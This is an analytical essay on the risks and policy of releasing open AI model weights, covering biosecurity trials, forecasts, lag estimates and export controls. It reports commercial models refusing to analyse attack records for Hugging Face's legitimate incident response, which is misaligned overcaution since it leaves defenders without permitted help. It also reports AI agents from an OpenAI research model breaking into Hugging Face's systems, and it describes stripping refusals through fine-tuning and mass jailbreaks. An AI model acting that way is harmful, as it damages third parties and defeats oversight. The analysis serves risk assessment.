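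The assumption that attacks become more likely in the same proportion is also doubtful. Real attackers would have to obtain the equipment and materials that the trial supplied, and carry out the steps as one project, which the participants did not do. But attackers could also work for longer than 156 hours, get help from other people, and already have some training. Experienced biologists, whom the trial did not include, might gain more from a model than novices do, because they can ask better questions and notice wrong answers.

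### Missing skill or bad advice

The result surprised many people because models had done so well on written tests. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Novices also do much better with AI on computer-based tasks. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The study covered eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. On three of the four sets with expert scores available, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet.

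The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on one test of 322 virology questions, experts averaged 22 per cent, novices with AI 28 per cent, and the latest models alone 55 to 61 per cent. The novices therefore missed much of the information the models could have provided. An attacker would have scored higher by copying the models' answers than by trying to improve on them.

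One explanation for the poor laboratory results is a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that earlier weapons programmes could not get from written instructions alone. Some of the trial's evidence fits this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show how to handle cells. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. But more than half of the internet group succeeded at that task, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor.

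Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity professionals rely too much on this barrier, since the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They write for SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, and have about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. The cell-growing result supports their argument, but fewer than one in ten participants completed all the core tasks, which counts against it unless something other than a lack of skill explains the failures.

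Bad advice from the models partly explains the lack of uplift. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They concentrated on DNA assembly, where participants first had to work out from the sequences which pieces of DNA would fit together, a choice that needs no manual skill. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who asked for materials had asked for the right ones, but only 12 completed the task, so the failures seemed to come from the hands-on lab work.

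But many of those 56 had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 33 used the right pieces in their last attempt, and only 29 of them also used a suitable method. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41 per cent, about twice the rate based on the original count. If all 60 had started with correct advice and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task, or 32 per cent of the AI group, compared with 18 per cent of the internet group. This is a high estimate, because the people who chose correctly were probably more capable than the rest.

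Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly worded questions better. This improvement in advice is a good reason to expect more uplift from newer models, but no publicly known trial has tested whether novices with 2026 models can carry out the advice in a laboratory. Active Site says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that it will repeat the work as models improve.

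### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer can also test the model itself before deciding whether to publish it. People can remove the safeguards from published weights, so OpenAI created and tested altered versions of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing the original in August 2025. It did not publish the altered versions.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) considers whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI's safety rules require stronger precautions. In biology, High means that a model gives novices enough extra help to create a known biological threat. The card also considers whether publishing the model would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

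In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Playing this attacker, they trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests and to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks. They then compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model whose refusals they had also turned off, and with the open models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

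The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, and its safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity either. The altered version generally did better in biology than existing open models, and on tests by SecureBio it scored about 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. But on most of OpenAI's biology tests, some existing open model matched or nearly matched the ordinary gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a small amount of danger, and OpenAI published it.

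OpenAI gave the other open models no comparable training. An attacker could have improved those too, so the test probably overstated what gpt-oss added. This error favours caution, which makes the conclusion more convincing. A more serious weakness is that OpenAI chose the tests, ran most of them, set the threshold and then decided whether to release its own product. The tests also consisted of questions for the model, whereas the High threshold is defined by how much the model helps people. Hong and colleagues' trial partly fills that gap. Its participants could use several models, including o3, and this access did not produce a large gain. But the results appeared half a year after OpenAI published the gpt-oss weights.

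The answer to OpenAI's second question depended on what its competitors had already published. If a new model scores 62 on a test of dangerous ability, publishing its weights adds 2 points if the best open model scores 60, but 22 points if the best open model scores 40. OpenAI could call the increase small partly because companies in China had published strong models in the preceding months.

The first question avoids this problem because the definition of High does not change when a competitor publishes something. If a developer asked only the second question, it could follow its rivals in small steps to any level of danger. But asking only the first might lead it to withhold a model when anyone could already download an equally dangerous one. OpenAI was right to ask both, though its rules leave open what to do if the answers conflict.

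### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

If people can remove a model's refusals, a developer may do better to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. OpenAI did this to a limited extent with gpt-oss. It filtered some harmful material out of the training data, especially on biological weapons, and cut its use of several biology datasets by about half. To test whether this made a difference, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not cut the data in the same way. With refusals trained away in both, the two models did about equally well in biology.

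Halving the data therefore seems to have had little effect. The comparison is rough, because the models differed in other ways too, and it doesn't show what removing all the data would do, since a model may learn the same material from the half that remains. Wallace and colleagues also inferred that if having twice as much biology data did not make o4-mini noticeably better, an attacker may not gain much by simply training gpt-oss on more of it.

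*Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes filtering training data more thoroughly to give open-weight models safeguards that are hard to tamper with. The reasoning is that a model trained to refuse still has the dangerous knowledge, so an attacker only has to undo the refusal, whereas an attacker with a filtered model must find the missing material and teach it to the model. This is a real obstacle for someone who does not know what is missing, but less of one for a specialist who can give the model the relevant papers while using it.

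The laboratory trial offers some indirect support for filtering. Wrong advice about DNA assembly seems to have stopped some novices who might otherwise have succeeded, so a model that knows less could protect people even after someone removes its refusals. But the same wrong advice would also stop a student with a legitimate project. Filtering is easiest when the dangerous material is a separate body of text, such as papers on enhancing particular pathogens. It is much harder to see what a developer could leave out to prevent cyberattacks without making the model worse at ordinary programming.

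### Forecasts of an AI-enabled epidemic

To estimate the probability of an attack, people have to combine the evidence on skill from trials and model tests with guesses about motives, materials and defences. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to make such estimates. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* calls this the largest study of expert opinion on how language models might enable the use of biological weapons.

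In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3 per cent. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if language models gained several specified abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The increase of 1.2 percentage points amounts to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, and preventing it would justify a considerable sacrifice.

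On these estimates, keeping such models proprietary could reduce the risk by at most 1.2 percentage points, and only if controlled access worked perfectly and every developer adopted it. A single company that withheld its weights would prevent less, because attackers would still have other models to use. The remaining 0.3 per cent risk would exist in either case.

A later survey by the institute allows a rare check on forecasts of this kind, because the forecasters predicted something that researchers then measured. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of Active Site's trial. They were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions.

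| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Whole panel | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists know the most about laboratory work, but they made the worst forecasts. With only 17 of them, this could be chance. However, the whole panel expected AI to more than double the success rate, and experts who overestimate what novices can do with a model may also overestimate the resulting risk. This is a reason for some doubt about the earlier figure of 1.5 per cent, although the panels were different and the trial tested only one step in the argument.

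The forecasters' median estimate of the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars of damage fell only slightly, from 0.3 per cent before they knew the results to 0.2 per cent afterwards. Of the 65 people who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The small change may be reasonable, since the definition includes accidental leaks from laboratories, which have little to do with novices or chatbots.

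The forecasters also disagreed widely, which the median does not show. In the first round, a quarter of them put the chance at 0.005 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at least 200 times higher, at 1 per cent or more. For an outbreak that kills 100,000 people, 0.005 per cent amounts to 5 expected deaths and 1 per cent to 1,000. The estimates were much closer in the second round, after the forecasters had seen the trial's results and each other's answers. But people can also converge by copying one another, so the agreement does not show that the new figure is more accurate.

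The two surveys are also in some tension. By early 2026, according to Hindustan Times, models working alone had reached about the level of teams of leading virologists on the virology test. That was one of the conditions under which the first panel expected the risk to rise to 1.5 per cent, yet the second panel's estimate fell to 0.2 per cent after the trial. The other conditions may not have been met. People may also give a test score more weight when they imagine it than when they have seen how little the models helped novices in a laboratory.

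### What the next test would have to show

These kinds of evidence also concern different attackers. Hong and colleagues tested students who had eight weeks and a free laboratory, while Wallace and colleagues imagined a skilled team with a large computing budget. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, James Zhang (2026) proposes that developers specify the attacker before running a test, using six attributes that include skill, money and time. Otherwise a developer could mistakenly apply a reassuring result about novices to a state laboratory.

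Zhang also quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. He is right if "safe" means certainly safe, but a test can still provide evidence that danger is less likely, as the laboratory trial did, and a decision to publish does not need more than that. This reassurance may not last, however. In the same month that Hong and colleagues published their results, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that its newest model would help moderately well-resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

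Trials are slow compared with the pace of model releases. Active Site's participants finished in August 2025 and the results appeared in February 2026, by which time developers had released newer models. Waiting for such a trial before every release would delay each one by at least eight months. A developer could instead base most release decisions on quick tests of the model, and run occasional trials to check how well those tests predict what people can do with it.

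A repeat of the trial would also need roughly 340 participants in each group, more than four times as many as in 2025, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in success from 5 to 10 per cent. Fewer would be enough if newer models have a larger effect. The second panel expected only 7 per cent of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11 per cent in 2030. The forecasters' median estimate of the risk of an outbreak would rise to 0.7 per cent if 25 per cent of participants succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it.

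## Open model weights after release, and the dispute over restricting them

A developer that publishes a model's weights can keep studying the model's dangers but can do little about any it finds. Tests before release therefore matter more for an open model than for a hosted one, which the developer can still change or switch off. The same loss of control makes it hard for a government to restrict an open model after its release.

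### What a developer gives up

While a model stays on its developer's machines, the developer can withdraw it, monitor its use, correct its faults and refuse requests. According to Zhang, the developer loses these powers when it publishes the weights, because people can then copy, alter and host the model without the developer's knowledge.

In June 2026 Anthropic obeyed the Commerce Department's order by disabling Fable 5 for every customer. Under such an order, the developer of an open model could only take down its own download page. Copies would remain on other sites and on private machines, and anyone who had one could share it.

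The think tank CNAS (2024) notes that providers of closed models can watch for dangerous uses "at least, in theory", while developers of open ones cannot. Monitoring does miss things, but it is an important defence against people who keep rephrasing a request until the model answers. Someone with a private copy of an open model can make thousands of attempts unobserved.

A developer that finds a dangerous fault in an open model can publish a repaired version, but nobody has to install it, and people who want the fault will keep the old version. Users can also create new faults by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning by well-meaning users can weaken a model's safeguards, and that standard tests often miss the change.

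Many safeguards are separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs, so someone who runs the model privately can leave them out. Fine-tuning can also remove the model's own refusals. Researchers have tried to make models forget dangerous knowledge instead. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a safety research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that the best methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining. Each step is a small adjustment to the weights, so this is a modest obstacle.

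A licence can forbid harmful uses, but the developer has to find out about a violation before it can sue. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's open models, whose licence prohibited military use.

This loss of control also benefits users, because nobody can take the model away from them. At the G7 summit in June 2026, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned of the damage if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch", as The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers can keep using it if the developer goes bankrupt, raises its prices or receives a government order. A developer that gives the hospital this security gives up the ability to recall the model from an attacker.

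### Kimi K3 and the difference between having weights and using them

Some people cannot run a model even when its weights are permanently available. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on its own servers on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models.

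K3 needs many accelerators because its weights are so large. At one byte per parameter, they fill 2.8 terabytes, the entire memory of 35 accelerators with 80 gigabytes each, and running the model takes additional memory. By contrast, the larger version of OpenAI's gpt-oss runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip, and the smaller version needs only 16 gigabytes.

This keeps K3 off most people's own computers, but it is a weak defence against anyone with money. At an illustrative rental price of $3 an hour per accelerator, 64 cost $192 an hour. A criminal group could afford that for a few days, but a small hospital probably could not afford it all year. The cost may therefore hinder defenders more than attackers, because defenders need protection continuously and attackers may need the model only briefly.

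The obstacle also shrinks over time, while the weights stay the same. If the cost of running K3 halved every year, the $192 would fall to $24 in three years. A developer that considers a release safe because few people can run the model should therefore estimate who will be able to run it later. Other people may train smaller models to imitate it. When the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, it also released six smaller models trained to imitate R1.

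Many users avoid the hardware problem by paying another company to host an open model. The UK AI Security Institute estimated the cost of a model processing 100 million tokens, or fragments of text, while attacking a simulated computer network. Commey reports that, at advertised prices, this came to about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for the open model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 71 with DeepSeek. However, a cheaper model may fail more often, and the estimates exclude the attacker's labour and the work of getting access to a real target. A hosting company can also monitor its customers, so they have less privacy than people who download a model and run it themselves.

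Moonshot had eleven days before the release of K3's weights to watch how people used the model, which was too short for a long trial with human participants. It had promised at launch to publish the weights by 27 July. It could still have broken the promise if something alarming had happened, but a date announced in advance is a weaker safeguard than a condition the model must meet. The staged release of GLM-5.3 came closer to such a condition, since its developer published the weights after completing safety evaluations.

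### How long a closed model stays ahead

Keeping a model's weights private withholds its capability from the public only until someone publishes a comparable model. Researchers estimate this delay by counting the months between the release of an open model and that of the earliest closed model that performed about as well.

The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that open models were 5 to 22 months behind closed ones, depending on the task, and has since put the lag at about four months. The UK AI Security Institute has measured the lag on cyber tasks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has assessed individual Chinese models. Bengio and colleagues give a broad range for the lag on common benchmarks, varying by capability.

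| Source of the estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Several types of task | 5 to 22 months |
| Epoch AI, later estimate | General capability | About 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, January to September 2025 | Cyber tasks | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best closed models | About 8 months |
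| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | About 6 months |
| Bengio and colleagues, July 2026 | Common benchmarks | 3 to 12 months |

The estimates suggest that the lag has shortened, but they are less precise than they look. The UK institute did not publish a breakdown by model for its 2025 figures. Its newer evidence on long attacks comes from only a handful of simulated networks, which it considers weaker evidence than its 70 shorter tasks. Estimates of the lag also depend on the dates used. The National Law Review describes Opus 4.6 as about six months older than GLM-5.2, but Opus 4.6 came out in February and GLM-5.2 in mid-June, about four months apart.

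A single score can hide the lag. According to The National Law Review, Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to top a major coding leaderboard, beating Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, but this doesn't show that it matched them at finding software flaws or planning experiments. Published lags also understate the leading laboratories' advantage, because laboratories use their best models internally before releasing them.

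The lag also differs from the time an attacker needs to catch up, so Commey does not use the institute's figures to estimate how quickly attackers find substitutes.

Even so, the estimates give a rough idea of how much time a developer can gain by withholding weights. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. If the UK institute's latest range of four to seven months applied to it, a comparable open model would appear between early August and early November. This extrapolates from other models, and an unusually large advance might take longer to match. After almost five months of Project Glasswing, open-source maintainers had fixed only about 9 per cent of the valid findings that Anthropic had reported to them. Volunteers working at that rate would need much longer than four to seven months, although a browser maker with a large staff could repair its browser in that time.

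### Documented misuse and benefit

Bengio and colleagues report that open-weight models are implicated in many incidents of misuse, and that AI misuse in general has grown steeply, particularly cyberattacks, "nudification" (altering photographs to make people appear naked) and other sexual abuse material. The evidence against open models is strongest for sexual images, where Kapoor and colleagues had already judged in early 2024 that the marginal risk was considerable.

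For other kinds of misuse, an offender's use of an open model doesn't show that the model's release made the offence possible, because the offender might have used a closed model instead. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems, so refusals by hosted models are not a reliable barrier.

Incident counts are also a poor way to compare open and closed models. The provider of a hosted model can search its records for misuse and publish what it finds. Nobody holds such records for an open model run on a private computer, so misuse becomes known only if a victim or investigator finds traces of it. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, and warned against treating this as evidence of safety. As with the virus papers of 2005 and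 2012, a few years without a known disaster can rule out a very high risk but not a moderate one.

Withholding a model's weights does not prevent harm from the developer's own use of the model. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. OpenAI investigated and traced the intrusion mainly to one of its own research models, which it was testing with reduced safeguards and had never released.

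Widespread use is the clearest sign that open models bring benefits. The National Law Review reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models, most of them open, handled about 61 per cent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many companies' models. It also reports that people have downloaded the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times. People evidently find open models useful or cheap, but these figures don't measure how much worse off they would be with only closed ones. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic benefits of open AI models and relied partly on studies of open-source software and open science.

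The most detailed account of open weights helping defenders comes from Hugging Face's response to the July intrusion. Its team used AI agents to analyse records of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker, reconstruct what had happened and identify the stolen credentials. Commercial models refused to analyse the records, so the team completed the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. This also kept the credentials and other sensitive material from reaching an outside company.

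The case shows that safeguards on hosted models can obstruct a legitimate defender during an emergency, but not how often they do. No second team analyzed the same records without an open model, so we don't know how much time GLM-5.2 saved. Hugging Face has unusually skilled staff and access to powerful computers, which a small hospital would lack. The company also has a commercial interest in open models, though it still advised providers to keep their safeguards. It advised defenders to have their own vetted model ready for work that hosted models refuse.

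### Whether other kinds of access can replace open weights

Hugging Face needed a capable model that would analyse attack records privately, but that does not mean the model had to be public. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues made this argument more generally in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They argued that some future models might be too dangerous to publish, and that developers could provide many of the benefits of openness in other ways, such as giving researchers controlled access, paying outsiders to find faults, or letting more people take part in decisions about a model.

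The events of July 2026 give this proposal mixed support. Ordinary controlled access failed when a defender needed it. A provider could partly solve this by approving defenders in advance and giving them a version with fewer refusals, as OpenAI planned with Astra. But an approved defender would still have to send its stolen credentials to the provider, and the provider or a government could withdraw its access. Seger and colleagues' alternatives also protect the public only until a comparable open model exists, which recent estimates suggest may take less than a year.

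Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system between full release and controlled access. Most models could stay open. If a model exceeded a danger threshold but was valuable to science, only approved researchers could download it, under security rules like those of UK Biobank, a large collection of medical data. Others could experiment with it in a closed environment without obtaining the weights. Some models might be too dangerous for any tier, and Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that most of the world would then go without them.

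A vetted download would have met Hugging Face's needs, since the team could have run the model privately without anyone else having it. But one dishonest or careless recipient can undo the restriction. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about two weeks the weights were circulating publicly. Conjecture's calculation about leaks also applies here. If 100 recipients each have a 99 per cent chance of keeping the weights secure, the chance that all of them do so is only 37 per cent. Unlike a leak of medical records, which may be partial, a copy of a model's weights gives the recipient the whole model.

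The tiers also need thresholds that different developers share. Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025, when Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek published the weights of a version of R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on combined benchmarks. The scores do not prove that R1 was equally dangerous, because general ability differs from skill at making weapons. But an attacker could choose whichever model had the weaker restrictions, so Anthropic's caution may have achieved little.

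Özcan and colleagues want developers to release a model's weights only when there is credible evidence that they can control the risks. How strict this requirement is depends on what counts as credible evidence. If developers must show that nobody could misuse a model, no capable model will pass, because tests can't prove this. If they must show only that hostile fine-tuning did not make the model more dangerous than existing ones, they can often meet the requirement, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Bengio and colleagues say that such tests of open models are still uncommon.

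The Singapore Consensus does not recommend for or against releasing open models in general. It says that opening some models could enable serious misuse even with safeguards, that keeping others closed could hold back science or concentrate power, and that still others could be dangerous either way. It recommends testing models under hostile retraining, filtering training data, tracing harmful models after release, and preparing society for misuse that nobody can prevent. Preparation best fits the short lags because it still helps after a comparable model has appeared elsewhere.

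### The industry's case against restriction

Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) sets out the opposing case. The version of 24 July has 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Mozilla and Hugging Face. The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified versions are very hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that restricting open models would be the wrong response, for both security and competitive reasons.

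The signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. Hugging Face's investigation supports this. But defenders need more than access, since somebody must also write, test and install the repairs. Özcan and colleagues' proposal would also give defenders access, without giving it to everyone. Expert opinion does not clearly favour the signatories' view that openness will strengthen defence. Zhang cites an early poll suggesting that more experts expect AI to help attackers in the short term, partly because an attacker needs only one weakness while a defender has to protect against all of them.

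The signatories also argue that a few closed models create single points of failure. The shutdown of Fable 5 is a good example, because one letter from the government cut off every customer. But open models can concentrate risk too. About 40 per cent of new derivative models on Hugging Face are based on Qwen. If Qwen has a hidden fault, thousands of models based on it may share the fault, and nobody can repair them all at once.

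Their comparison with open-source software has a similar limitation. Programmers can read software, find the faulty line and change it, but outsiders who discover dangerous behaviour by testing a model's weights usually cannot locate its cause among billions of numbers. Open weights do help researchers study the problem, and this may lead to better methods for future models.

The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". This is reasonable for a hosted model, whose provider can add a safeguard after the first incident. For open weights, the evidence would come after release, when the decision can no longer be reversed. Society may accept that risk in return for the benefits if the possible harm is small, such as more spam, but if the possible harm is an epidemic, the rule would allow protections only after one had occurred.

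Kapoor and colleagues make a more defensible demand in their 2024 framework, which is to assess what a release adds to existing dangers. Tests can serve as evidence before anyone suffers harm. But the framework's conclusions soon become outdated. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws to be low, based on the models of early 2024. Two years later, Mythos Preview was writing working exploits for a browser. The framework would now probably lead to a different conclusion for the first open model of that ability, and to another for the second, which would add much less danger. Developers therefore have to repeat the analysis for each release.

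Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run their own models, and Commey notes that a company may publish a model to weaken a competitor's product while other people are harmed by misuse. A company that sells controlled access earns money from a restriction whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer. The signatories Microsoft and the Linux Foundation were also launch partners in Project Glasswing, which gave them access to Mythos Preview, a restricted model that most defenders had to do without.

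### American policy and the limits of export controls

US policy has mostly encouraged open models. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of some advanced closed models. The rule excluded published weights, because officials cannot license the export of a file that anyone can download. Oddly, a company would have needed permission to send its weights to one foreign customer but not to publish them. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule before companies had to comply, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported open-weight models.

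In 2026 some officials began to consider targeted restrictions on Chinese open models. Tech Policy Press describes these as retaliation for alleged "adversarial distillation", in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a competitor's model without permission. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. Lawfare also reports that more than 230 other companies and organisations joined Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta in warning against broad restrictions.

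Retaliating for copying would justify different rules than preventing misuse would. Sanctions for distillation could apply to a harmless model that a company had trained by copying another, but not to a dangerous one that it had trained without copying. If a government justified such sanctions on safety grounds, its later warnings about dangerous models would be less believable.

Whether open models should undergo the same testing as closed ones is a separate question from whether to ban them. A writer in Tech Policy Press agrees that a ban would be "a terrible idea", but objects to exempting open models from requirements to reduce AI risks. The objection is strong, because an exemption from government testing would mean the least scrutiny for the only releases that nobody can reverse. Developers of open models may answer that testing delays favour large companies, which can more easily withstand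 them. That is a reason to make the tests quick and free for small developers, and to limit them to the most capable models, but not to abandon them.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, but only at the right "chokepoints". One candidate is the supply of advanced chips. Limiting US chip exports may slow the training of future Chinese models, but it does nothing about those already trained. The policy has also been inconsistent. In January 2026 the US government relaxed its rules to let some buyers in China apply for H200-class chips, which it had previously refused by default.

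Restrictions could also target hosting companies, because most people cannot run a model as large as K3 themselves. A rule could require American hosts to monitor for misuse of open models or to refuse to host certain ones. This would affect opportunistic users most, because a foreign government or a well-funded criminal group could rent computers elsewhere. The rule would also do little about small models that run on a single chip.

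A general ban on open weights would be harder still to enforce, and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether a government could implement one at all. It could punish a known American company for publishing a new model, but to remove an existing model from circulation, it would have to find every copy, including those abroad. Zhang notes that British and American government bodies have recognised limits on the release of advanced weights as one of the strongest possible safeguards, but that there is no clear procedure for deciding when to impose them.

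### Whether publishing weights is speech

A US law that stopped a developer from publishing weights might violate the First Amendment. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech. The closest precedents concern computer code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export restrictions on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming.

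People publish, study and build on model weights as they do source code, but nobody wrote the weights and hardly anyone can learn an idea by reading them. A court could treat them as a machine that people use, in which case the government could regulate them much as it regulates other dangerous products. The court could also protect some publications and not others, because a small model that researchers release with an explanation of its internal calculations communicates more than a large file that a company uploads for customers to run.

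Even if model weights were legally protected, the government could restrict them if it showed a compelling interest and chose the least restrictive means, as it would have to for a dual-use paper. It could probably defend a short delay for testing more easily than a permanent ban on all models above a certain size.

Vagle recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections, however the courts eventually decide. The Supreme Court imposed such protections on film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), requiring censors to decide quickly, to go to court if they wanted to stop a film, and to bear the burden of proof there. Similar rules for licensing weights would prevent officials from blocking a model by never answering an application. The developer would also learn the reasons for a refusal, which Anthropic said it did not receive in writing in June. But judges would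 need a way to examine dangerous test results in private, and a quick decision is difficult when the relevant trial takes months.

### When equivalent weights appear abroad

A country that restricts its own developers delays public access to a capability only until a foreign developer publishes something equivalent. Suppose an American company could publish a model in January, a Chinese company will publish an equally capable one in June, and public availability causes 4 units of harm and 3 units of benefit each month. An American ban prevents a net loss of 1 unit a month for five months, or 5 units in total. From June onwards, the harm and the benefit both occur with or without the ban. If the ban stays in place and harms American companies and researchers by 0.2 units a month, that harm will offset the 5 units after another 25 months.

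Such a ban is therefore more useful as a temporary measure. It only postpones the harm unless defenders use the five months to repair systems. If they repair enough to reduce the monthly harm from 4 to 2, the public release in June brings a net benefit.

A contributor to Just Security argues that ending American open-weight development probably could not slow China, and would lead the rest of the world to build on Chinese models instead. This is plausible, since Qwen and DeepSeek are widely used. It is a good objection to a permanent ban on American releases, but a weaker one to delaying them for a month of testing, because few users would switch suppliers over so short a wait.

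Banning the use of foreign open models at home would do even less to prevent misuse, because businesses and hospitals would comply while criminals could still download the models from another country. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, to investigate the attack on its systems, so a ban on Chinese models could have prevented the best-documented defensive use of open weights. A government that suspected hidden faults in foreign models might still have reason to keep them out of sensitive systems, but the purpose would be to protect users from the models rather than to prevent misuse.

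The calculation changes if the foreign country also restricts its developers. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the weights of some advanced models, and invited public comment until 15 November. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry cited the risk that malicious groups would use AI to attack critical infrastructure. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies immediately, before the government had finalised the rules.

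The draft would affect models that have at least two trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. The Straits Times describes these as additional conditions for models trained on "important data", data whose leak could endanger national security or social stability. In *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, Shivam (2026) treats them as separate grounds for control and mentions a further threshold based on training compute. The first reading would cover far fewer models. On either reading, the criteria measure size and rank rather than danger. A company might avoid the size threshold with a slightly smaller model, and a model could drop out of the top ten because competitors had improved, without becoming safer.

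It is also uncertain how much the draft would restrict open weights. It does not cover open-source technology that is already public, and it promises simplified procedures, such as automatic licences, for other open-source exports. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and APIs. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published that month, presents the draft as a possible shift in China's long support for openness and considers the consequences for countries that want control over their own AI. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply, though it is not doing so now. A country that chose Chinese open models to avoid depending on American companies would depend on China for new versions, though not for those it had already downloaded.

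If both countries withheld models above a similar level of danger, each restriction would stay effective for longer. In the earlier example, suppose China also blocks its company's June release, and that no other developer can match the model until June of the following year. The restrictions then prevent a net loss of 1 a month for 17 months, more than three times as much as the American ban alone. Each government would need a way to check that the other's developers were complying, but would not need to trust the other's motives. Bengio and colleagues describe managing open-weight risks as an area of mutual interest because a model published in one country can cause harm in all of them.

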